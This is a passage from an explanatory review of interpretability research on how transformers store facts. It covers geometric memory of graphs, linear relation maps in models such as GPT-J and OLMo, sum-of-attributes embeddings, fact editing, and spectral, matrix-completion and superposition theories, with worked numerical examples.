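On the small graphs, the Node2Vec embeddings were much tidier than the transformer's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that the transformer has the same spectral bias but mixes its geometry with a lookup table, which the simple Node2Vec model can't store in the usual way. If so, changes to the architecture or training could make a transformer's memory more geometric. This might improve its reasoning about stored facts, but it could also make a fact harder to edit or remove without affecting others.

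The conjecture is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from comparing the shapes of embeddings. The two-layer analysis can't test it, because it leaves out the competition between geometric memory and a lookup table. There is also no agreed way to measure how much of a deep network's memory is geometric and how much works like a lookup table.

### Earlier findings and a small replication

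Several earlier studies had found parts of this pattern. Khona and colleagues trained transformers to find paths in graphs of 200 nodes and saw embeddings that reflected distance. But their paths varied in length, so the network could learn short ones first, and the test paths overlapped with the training paths. Other studies covered only two-step reasoning. Jiang and colleagues had contrasted structured embeddings with associative memory, but suggested that the structure mattered only when a network was too small to store the associations separately. The results for wide networks on small graphs are evidence against that.

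Not every network trained on a graph can find new paths. In a study by Wang, Shen and colleagues, transformers trained on graphs of under 500 nodes could produce only paths, or parts of paths, that they had seen in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect this is because the training data contained only whole paths, without separate examples of the edges.

*Geometric Memory Reproduction* (Poveda, July 2026) reports an informal attempt to repeat the experiments on a much smaller scale, with mixed results. On a graph of about 22 nodes, a transformer trained on the first step finished with 100% accuracy on held-out leaves, compared with 33% when its embeddings were frozen. But the frozen version had briefly reached 100% earlier in training, and neither version produced a complete held-out path. *Geometric Memory* (Poveda, 2026) describes a larger trial, with 1,000 branches at the root,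 which ran out of computing budget about an eighth of the way through. At that point, accuracy was 100% on the training paths and 0% on the test paths.

Poveda also found that the Node2Vec embeddings moved further from the Laplacian's eigenvectors during training. His graphs, training schedules and measures, including his measure of alignment, differ too much from the originals for these results to be strong evidence against the original findings. But they do suggest that the effect is sensitive to how the network is trained.

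All of these graphs are artificial, and the main transformer is small by current standards. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is far from clear that the findings extend to natural language, where names often span several tokens and the same relation can be worded in many ways. They also think associative memory is enough to explain unconnected facts. Facts about people and places do overlap, however, and *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the geometric account to networks that store several facts about each subject.

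## Factual recall in language models: linear relations and overlapping vectors

The graphs in the previous section were lists of artificial facts, but language models also store real ones, such as "the capital of France is Paris". For about half of the relations in the main study of this question, a single linear map turns the model's activation for the subject (France) into its answer (Paris). Such maps work well for capitals but fail almost completely for parents and chief executives. One possible explanation for these maps, from a theory published in May 2026, is that a subject's embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each fact about it. Small networks learn this arrangement when they memorise artificial facts, but the evidence that large language models store facts this way is much weaker.

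### One linear map per relation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from a subject to an object, such as from "France" to "Paris". They recorded the activation s at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and the final-layer activation o, from which the model predicts the next token. Many non-linear steps lie between the two. For each relation, they tried to replace all of these steps with

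o ≈ βWs + b,

where the matrix W and the vector b are specific to the relation.

They calculated W from the model instead of training it. For each of eight examples, they measured how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, then averaged the results to get W. The vector b is the average of o − Ws over the same examples. Because this W underestimated how much o changes with s, they multiplied it by a constant β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J, their main model.

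A linear map can work even if the word pairs share no offset. In this invented example, W rotates every vector by a quarter turn, and b is zero.

| Country | Activation | Capital | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (−4, 2) |
| Japan | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| Peru | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (−1, 3) |

The same W gives all three capitals, but the offsets point in different directions. Hernandez and colleagues tested a version that only adds an offset, as in word-vector arithmetic, and found that it matched the model's output much less often than the full map did. A relation can therefore be linear in this sense without its pairs forming parallelograms.

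### How well the maps work

The first test, faithfulness, measures how often the map gives the same next token as the model for new subjects. The second, causality, runs the map backwards to change the model's answer. In the example, going from "Paris" to "Tokyo" changes the output by (−1, −2). Undoing the quarter turn gives (−2, 1), and adding this to "France" gives (1, 2), the activation for "Japan". In a real model, a full inverse would magnify noise in directions that W barely uses, so the researchers inverted only the strongest directions.

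Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. In 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model for most subjects. The edits did better, producing the new answer 81% of the time on average. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the faithfulness test on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with a slightly different procedure. All figures below are percentages.

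| Relation | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and largest city | 92 | 99 | 92 |
| Country and capital | 88 | 99 | 88 |
| Athlete and sport | 76 | 94 | 95 |
| Country and currency | 58 | 98 | 40 |
| Company and headquarters | 21 | 49 | 54 |
| Person and father | 7 | 28 | 7 |
| Company and chief executive | 6 | 31 | 5 |

GPT-J named the right chief executive for 69 companies, so the model had these facts despite the low score. It must retrieve them in some way that a single linear map doesn't capture. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer.

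The maps also depend on the layer. They did much worse when applied to the subject's embedding, before the early layers had added information about the subject. For athletes and their sports, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J, then failed, possibly because later layers discard facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. When the answer came directly after the athlete's name, the map kept improving in later layers.

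A map can recover a fact even when the model outputs something else. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence again. GPT-J gave the true answer in 2% of these cases, but applying the map to the activation for the subject recovered it in 54%.

Both studies score only the first token of an answer, which can make a map look better than it is. OLMo-3-7B answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the dataset of people and their universities, and a map that always gave this token would match all 54. Two relations about the years presidents were born or elected initially scored 100% because the first token was just a space. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

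### The effect of training frequency

Some facts are much more common in text than others, which may explain part of the difference between relations. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared the quality of the linear maps with how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training data. This frequency had a correlation of 0.82 with causality, a measure of the maps' quality. Causality was above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together often enough, and the threshold differed between models.

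| Model | Approximate number of co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

The survey by Lee and colleagues overstates this result for companies and chief executives, because Merullo and colleagues don't report a complete absence of linear structure. In the GPT-J results above, the map for this relation was very poor, but edits based on it still succeeded 31% of the time.

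The evidence on frequency is correlational, and common relations differ from rare ones in other ways. A country's capital is one of the first things that texts mention about it, for example, whereas a person's father usually isn't. In OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. (They counted whole documents that contained both names, and they measured faithfulness instead of causality, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable.)

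They found a better predictor of faithfulness that uses no information about the relation. They built a similar linear map from the prompt "... is known for", filled in with other subjects of the same type, such as other countries. They applied this map to each subject and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to the question about the relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. A relation therefore seems to be linear mainly when its answer is already prominent in the subject's activation.

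The correlation was lower in the six other models, at 0.43 to 0.69. Qwen3 8B, one of the six, reached only 0.34 with the original prompt, which the researchers changed after seeing this result. The method also predicts individual facts poorly, partly because names are ambiguous. For the actor Barry Sobel, the map gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit a Brazilian rabbi named Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it gave words about machining, because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

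### A subject as the sum of its facts

Ravfogel and colleagues proposed that a transformer could store facts in a way that produces linear relations. In their proposal, each subject's embedding is a sum of vectors, one for each of the subject's attributes. The MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token's vector separately, then selects the attribute that matches the relation.

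In a simplified version with one subject and three relations, the attributes have the codes Warsaw = (1, 1, 0), physicist = (1, 0, 1) and Polish = (0, 1, 1). The embedding of "Marie Curie" has nine numbers, with a block of three for each relation. It is the sum of three vectors, each with one attribute's code in that attribute's block and zeros elsewhere. A query for her occupation adds the occupation relation's vector, which subtracts 1 from every number outside the occupation block.

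| | Birthplace | Occupation | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "Marie Curie" | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Vector for "occupation" | −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Sum | 0, 0, −1 | 1, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The three blocks add up to (1, 0, 1). The dot product of this sum with the code for "physicist" is 2, and with each of the other two codes it is 1, so the network outputs "physicist". The MLP contains no facts about Marie Curie, and the same weights would work for any other subject.

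The network needs the ReLU, which is non-linear, to choose between relations. But once the relation is fixed, the network just copies one block, which is a linear map of the kind Hernandez and colleagues looked for.

### Storage compared with lookup tables

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that this method can store R facts about each of N subjects with embeddings of 6R log N + 1 numbers and an MLP whose width is proportional to R log N. Both sizes depend on log N because codes of length proportional to log N can distinguish N attributes. Doubling the number of subjects from 4,096 to 8,192 increases log N by a twelfth.

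With fixed random embeddings, the attention and MLP weights must store the facts, so the number of these weights must grow roughly in proportion to NR. The sum-of-attributes method stores the facts in the embedding table instead. This can save computation, because the model looks up only one row of the table for each token. But it doesn't compress the facts, because the table grows with the number of subjects, and the total number of parameters is similar for both methods.

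The method also scales poorly to questions that combine facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" To answer a question with k steps in one pass, a network needs either an MLP wide enough to act as a lookup table or embeddings that contain the answers to every chain of k relations. With R relations, each subject has R^k such chains, so 10 relations and three steps give 1,000. If the network instead writes out each intermediate answer, it can look up that person's embedding and treat the next step as a new one-step question.

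### Whether training finds this solution

To test whether gradient descent would find this arrangement, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations per subject, or 65,536 facts, the networks memorised every fact using 128-dimensional embeddings. When the researchers froze the input embeddings at random values, the networks needed 512 dimensions.

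They then fixed the number of relations at eight and varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. As the theory predicts, each doubling of the subjects increased the required length by a roughly constant amount when the embeddings were trainable, and roughly doubled it when the embeddings were frozen and the MLP had a fixed width.

The trained embeddings also had the predicted structure. For each relation, a linear map fitted on some subjects could recover the attribute almost perfectly from the embeddings of others. With frozen embeddings, such maps did no better than chance.

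The strongest evidence comes from giving a trained network new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues froze the MLP and drew a new set of random facts. They used the linear maps they had already fitted to calculate an embedding for each subject that contained its new attributes. With these embeddings, the network answered many of the new questions correctly without more training, so the MLP had learned a general method of selection.

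A network whose embeddings were too short, at 48 numbers each, answered 59% of the questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave an attribute of the right subject but for the wrong relation, as if answering "Polish" when asked for Marie Curie's birthplace. Random errors would fit this pattern 0.37% of the time. A network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy made this mistake in 39% of its errors. When there isn't room for separate blocks, the attributes overlap, as features do in superposition, and the MLP can't always separate them.

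### Evidence from pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained linear probes on five pretrained language models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They trained the probes to predict the output vector of the answer's first token from the activation at the subject's last token. On a benchmark of Wikipedia facts, limited to those the models could recall, the probes ranked the right token first 53 to 55% of the time in three of the models. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 14 to 18% of the time.

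The probes worked best about 50 to 80% of the way through the models. Each prediction scored 1 if the right token ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, and so on. For facts about people, the probes averaged 0.69 at the best layer and 0.44 on the input embeddings. Much of the structure appears only after several layers, unlike in the small networks.

These results don't show where a model stores its facts. Rohweder and colleagues point out that the early layers could look up a subject's attributes in their weights and add them to its activation. Later layers could then select one, as in the Marie Curie example. Linear relations in the middle layers are therefore compatible with a lookup table in the earlier ones.

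Another of their experiments fits the simple block model poorly. They chose 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. OLMo-3-7B named both cities correctly for all 22, and the linear map for capitals gave the right capital for 12. They then replaced the map's W with the one for largest cities and kept its b. Under the block model, the map should then give the largest city, but it still gave the right capital for 12 countries, although b alone gave none. With a W for currencies, it gave the right capital for six. In OLMo-3-7B, much of the information about which relation to use seems to be in b, and the maps for different relations partly overlap.

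### Editing a fact without changing others

If a subject's attributes occupy separate blocks, changing one shouldn't affect the others. Replacing the middle block of the vector for "Marie Curie" with a code for "chemist" would leave her birthplace and language unchanged. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in their small networks by making the smallest change to a subject's vector that would swap one attribute. When the vectors were long enough, the answer for that relation usually changed and the answers for the other relations usually stayed the same. The edits by Hernandez and colleagues in pretrained models are weaker evidence, because their causality score measures only whether the requested answer changed.

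Editing is harder when facts depend on each other. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), Nishi and colleagues trained transformers on artificial facts that formed a structured graph, then used standard editing methods to change individual facts in the weights. The edits distorted the representations of entities they weren't meant to affect, and the models became worse at recalling and reasoning about other facts. The researchers found similar effects in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

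The two sets of results are compatible. The facts in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments were random, so changing one had no implications for the rest, and each edit changed only one subject's vector. Nishi and colleagues changed weights that many entities share, in networks whose facts had a common structure. For example, if the months are arranged in a circle and an edit makes July the month after March, March cannot be next to both February and July unless other months move too.

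## How far the linear results explain geometric memory

Word embeddings and memorised graphs have similar geometry partly because both follow the top eigenvectors of a table of pairs. Most theories of why this happens assume a constraint, such as short embeddings, that the graph experiments did not impose. Regularities in the data and superposition explain less, because geometry also formed in an irregular graph and in networks with many spare dimensions. None of these theories covers a deep network that could store the same facts as a lookup table.

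### What each factorisation theory assumes

If embeddings keep every eigenvector of a table, their dot products just reproduce the table. The embeddings reveal distances between items that never appeared together only if something removes or shrinks the lower eigenvectors. The theories differ on what removes or shrinks them.

Saxe and colleagues studied two-layer linear networks trained to minimise squared error. According to Karkada and colleagues, that work showed that such a network arranges its representations in a circle when its artificial data come from a repeating lattice. These networks learn the strongest components of a table first. With separate input and output embeddings, the path A–B–C–D from the section on memorised graphs has two components of size 1.62 and two of size 0.62. Node A's scores with the other nodes depend on how many of these components the network has learned.

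| Components learned | A with B | A with C | A with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two strongest | 0.72 | 0 | 0.45 |
| All four | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Partway through training, A has a positive score with D, although the two never appear together. C scores 0 because one of the two components is a zigzag, which favours nodes an odd number of steps apart. By the end, the scores match the adjacency matrix exactly, so the extra information is gone. As Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out, this theory therefore needs either early stopping or embeddings too short to hold all the components.

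Short embeddings are a reasonable assumption for word2vec, which fits tens of thousands of words into a few hundred dimensions. Other theories rely on different constraints. For example, analyses of DeepWalk, which embeds graphs using random walks, assume that the network trains on nodes several steps apart. The table compares these theories, largely as Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe them, and includes the cross-entropy analysis by Zhao and colleagues discussed below.

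| Analysis | Training objective | What suppresses the lower eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec and PMI | Negative sampling | Short embeddings |
| Saxe and colleagues | Squared error | Short embeddings or early stopping |
| Karkada, Simon and colleagues, on word2vec | Weighted squared error | Short embeddings or early stopping |
| DeepWalk | Predicting nodes several steps away | The multi-step targets |
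| Zhao and colleagues | Cross-entropy | A penalty on large weights in a simplified model |
| Node2Vec experiments on small graphs | Cross-entropy | None of these |

The 100-dimensional embeddings in the Node2Vec experiments had enough dimensions for an arrangement with no global information, like the earlier example in which dot products showed only which nodes were linked. Such an arrangement needs at most one dimension per edge, and the 4×4 grid has 24 edges and the ring has 15. The trained embeddings still used only two dimensions.

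Longer training also has opposite effects in the two kinds of theory. It adds the lower eigenvectors with squared error, but removed them in the Node2Vec experiments. Early stopping may still be necessary in Node2Vec, but only to keep all the embeddings from becoming the same.

The change of objective from squared error to cross-entropy is an obvious possible cause, but existing analyses of cross-entropy don't establish this. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, Thrampoulidis made the problem tractable by freezing one layer, and Zhao and colleagues by studying a simplified model with a penalty on weights. Zhao and colleagues found that the weights grow without limit and only their direction converges. The Node2Vec embeddings instead seemed to approach a point where the gradient is zero. Zhao and colleagues' models have separate input and output vectors, which may account for the difference.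 The graph experiments show that the usual constraints aren't necessary, but no one has fully proved what takes their place.

### The matrix-completion explanation

Huang and colleagues proposed that the structure comes instead from filling in missing entries. Suppose training supplies three entries of a two-by-two table of two-step facts, and all three are 1. Any value for the fourth entry fits the data. One way to choose it is to minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which for a symmetric table are the sizes of its eigenvalues. The sum is 2.24 if the missing entry is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 if the entry is 1. A network biased towards a low nuclear norm would therefore infer a fact missing from its training data.

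Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite earlier work that found this preference in gradient descent when a network stores a table as a product of matrices. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that two-step reasoning appeared only when an attention layer kept its key and query matrices separate instead of merging them into one.

Matrix completion can't be the whole explanation, because a geometry also formed in a network trained only on edges. That network's training data contained every link, so any other pair of nodes was unlinked and there were no missing entries to fill in. Matrix completion could still explain why training on reasoning questions strengthens a geometry.

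Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that a preference for a low nuclear norm might operate even here, because the data don't fully determine the scores. For example, if the adjacency matrix of the four-node path is used as the table of scores, its nuclear norm is 4.47. Subtracting 0.5 from every score reduces the norm to 3.24 without changing any of the softmax probabilities. Tables with different nuclear norms can therefore fit the edges equally well. But the subtraction doesn't put distant nodes in order, so the example shows that the objection is incomplete, not that the preference produces a geometry.

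### Regular data and arbitrary facts

The theories of word embeddings also start from regularities in text. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, parallelograms appear because attributes such as gender affect a word's neighbours independently, and the circle of months appears because co-occurrence depends on the interval between two months. By contrast, Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe their analysis as agnostic about structure in the table. Their networks memorise edges that nobody could infer from the others.

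Their graphs do have overall regularities, though. Rotating the 15-node ring by one place leaves it unchanged, so the eigenvectors of its adjacency matrix are sines and cosines, as they are for the months. The symmetry theory therefore predicts the circle seen in the ring's embeddings.

The path-star graph looks the same after any two of its paths swap places. This symmetry produces a large group of eigenvectors in which the root's value is 0 and the other nodes on any one path all have the same sign. If each path has six nodes, counting the root, the values after the root are 0.5, 0.87, 1, 0.87 and 0.5, multiplied by a number specific to that path. The leaf therefore has the same value as the first node after the root, which would explain why leaves ended up near the first nodes of their own paths in the trained embeddings.

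Symmetry can't be necessary for a geometry to form, because one also formed in a small irregular graph whose two separate parts had no such symmetry. Symmetry seems to determine the shape of a geometry rather than whether one forms.

A large random graph would be a sharper test. In Karkada and colleagues' account of the months, the important eigenvalues are large because many words depend on the same hidden variable, the time of year. A random graph has no such variable. Suppose 1,000 nodes are linked at random, with an average of 10 neighbours each. One eigenvector, which is nearly constant, has an eigenvalue of about 10, and by a standard result all the others have eigenvalues below about 6.3. If the same nodes instead form a ring, with each linked to the nearest five on either side, more than 80 wave-shaped eigenvectors have eigenvalues above 6.3, and the largest of these eigenvalues are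 almost 10.

The hidden-variable account therefore predicts that no broad pattern will stand out in the random graph, and that the embeddings won't help recover an erased link. The spectral bias that Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe would presumably still favour the top eigenvectors, but these would no longer correspond to a simple layout. These predictions are inferences from the two theories, and the researchers did not test a large random graph.

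The random facts used by Ravfogel and colleagues come closest. Each of their relations paired the same 4,096 items with one another at random, so the facts formed a random graph with up to 16 kinds of link. The structure the researchers found in the trained embeddings was local, in that a linear map could read each subject's own attributes, which are its immediate neighbours in the graph.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a geometry can do with random facts. Consider a transformer that must answer questions of two or more steps without writing out the intermediate answers. If it has to be able to handle any such set of facts, with N subjects and R relations, its other weights must hold at least

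(R − 1)N log₂(N/e) − (N + R)D

bits, where D is the number of bits in one embedding and e is 2.718. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the weights can avoid storing facts only if each embedding has at least about 158 bits. A second bound applies when the number of subjects is much larger than the square of the number of possible chains of relations. In that case, the embedding size needed to keep facts out of the weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of chains.

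The path-star graph avoids this problem because knowing which path a node is on is enough to answer the question at any distance. Much of geometric memory's success at finding paths may therefore come from the regularity of the graphs, even if the edges are arbitrary.

### Why superposition doesn't explain closeness

Superposition explains how a network can fit more vectors than it has dimensions. For independent, sparse features, the network keeps the vectors nearly perpendicular, which is what a lookup table needs to keep its entries distinct. In its basic form, superposition therefore does not explain why two places that never appear together would have similar embeddings, so it fits associative memory better than geometric memory.

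Results on correlated features come closer to explaining geometric memory. In Prieto and colleagues' small networks, correlated features formed a circle, but only when dimensions were scarce. The memorised ring formed a geometry with 512 dimensions and no weight decay, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain that geometry.

Correlation between two nodes' neighbours also captures only short distances. On the path A–B–C–D, A and C have similar rows in the adjacency matrix because both are linked to B. A and D share no neighbour, so their rows don't overlap. To place D further from A than C is, a model needs information that passes along the whole chain, which the top eigenvectors contain. Karkada and colleagues attribute the circles in Prieto and colleagues' networks to approximately keeping the top principal components. If they are right, correlated features are another case of factorisation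 rather than a separate explanation.

Ravfogel and colleagues connect superposition to stored facts more directly, since each subject's embedding in their networks is a sum of vectors for its attributes. But closeness between subjects mainly causes errors in these networks. When the embeddings have too few dimensions, the network sometimes gives an attribute of a subject with a similar embedding, though more often it confuses the right subject's own attributes. With 48 dimensions, the correct attribute had a median rank of 3 out of 4,096 when the network answered incorrectly. On the path-star graph, by contrast, the similarity between a leaf and the first node of its path helps the network give the right answer.

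### Whether either geometry reduces to the other

Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider linear analogies related to geometric memory but "neither reducible to nor reducible from" it. For example, a network can have global geometry without a constant offset if it places the nodes of a ring in order around a circle. Nearby nodes then have similar embeddings, but the step from each node to the next points in a different direction. In any number of dimensions, the steps around a ring must add up to zero because they return to the starting point, so they could all be equal only if each were zero.

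Constant offsets can also exist without any information about distance, as in this invented example.

| Country | Embedding | Capital | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Paris | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Spain | (0, 1, 0, 0) | Madrid | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Portugal | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Lisbon | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

Every capital differs from its country by (0, 0, 0, 1), so all the parallelograms are perfect. But the three countries are equally far apart, even though Spain borders both of the others and France doesn't border Portugal. Someone who had only these embeddings could complete analogies about capitals but couldn't work out the route from France to Portugal.

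The best case for a closer connection is that some graphs produce parallelograms. Suppose a network memorises only the three links between countries and their capitals, and keeps the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. These give each country the same coordinates as its capital, so every offset is zero. Suppose the graph also has a node called "country" linked to all three countries and a node called "city" linked to all three capitals. The positive eigenvalues are then 2.30, 1.30, 1 and 1. The eigenvector for 1.30 gives all the countries one value and all the capitals the opposite value, while the other three give each country the same value as its capital. After the usual scaling by the square root of the eigenvalue, every capital differs from its country by 0.56 in the same single coordinate, so the parallelograms are exact.

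The nodes "country" and "city" play the same role here as context words do in ordinary text, so analogies could be a special case of factorised storage that appears when many items share the same attributes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues define geometric memory in two ways. Their broad definition includes any factorised storage of the graph, and word-vector analogies come close to meeting it. Their narrower definition also requires the scores to reflect distance, and the table of capitals does not meet it. Storage that meets the broad definition need not produce parallelograms. If a deeper network also kept the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue −1, they would add a different offset to each pair.

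The circle of months also supports a connection, because it survived when Karkada and colleagues erased the months' co-occurrences with each other. As in geometric memory, the embeddings reflect relations that the network never saw directly. But the circle was still supported by the months' co-occurrences with many other seasonal words.

The same mathematics applies to a memorised ring as to the circle of months, but the ring's shape depends on every link, whereas the circle does not depend on any single count. The largest eigenvalues of the 15-node ring are 2, 1.83 and 1.34, with the last two each occurring twice, and removing one link can shift an eigenvalue by as much as 1. The removal turns the ring into a path, and the top eigenvectors then place its ends far apart.

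### Lookup and geometry in deep networks

Even a complete theory of two-layer networks would not solve the main puzzle. In the Node2Vec model, each dimension of the embeddings can be analysed separately, and no matrix lies between the embeddings to hold a lookup table. A deeper network has such a matrix, W, and the score of two nodes is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). During training, W and the embeddings affect each other's updates. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, Saxe and colleagues had to assume special starting weights to keep the components separate in their analysis.

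A rough calculation may explain why the starting values mattered so much in the experiments on the 15-node ring. In a small step of plain gradient descent on one score, the change to W raises the score in proportion to |Φ(u)|²|Φ(v)|², and the changes to the two embeddings raise it in proportion to |WΦ(v)|² + |WᵀΦ(u)|². The embeddings had 512 numbers each, and the entries of W started with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the embeddings also start at 0.02, the change to W has about half the effect of the changes to the embeddings. If they start at 1, it has about 1,250 times the effect. W can then fit the edges before the embeddings have moved far, so the model stores the edges as a lookup table.

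This covers only the first step, and optimisers that rescale each step, such as AdamW, would give different numbers. It also doesn't explain why a higher learning rate made the embeddings more geometric even when they started at 1.

The result resembles the distinction between "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close to their starting values, and "rich" training, in which the network learns new features. But Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that the comparison is imperfect, because W has to change substantially to become a lookup table.

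They also suggest that transformers may learn a less tidy geometry than Node2Vec because of the lack of pressure towards one. If so, the constraints in the older theories could still matter in practice, by making a model less likely to learn a lookup table. A study by Wang and colleagues found that making a model larger can harm its ability to combine stored facts, possibly because of "excessive memorization". Noroozizadeh and colleagues interpret this as associative memory taking over, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

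A direct test would have to measure both kinds of storage in one network. The network's errors could help distinguish them. Ravfogel and colleagues found that networks with trained embeddings erred mostly by confusing related facts, while networks with frozen embeddings made this kind of error much less often at a similar accuracy. For a graph, one could check whether a network's wrong answers tend to be nodes two or three steps away, as expected from a geometry, or nodes from anywhere in the graph.
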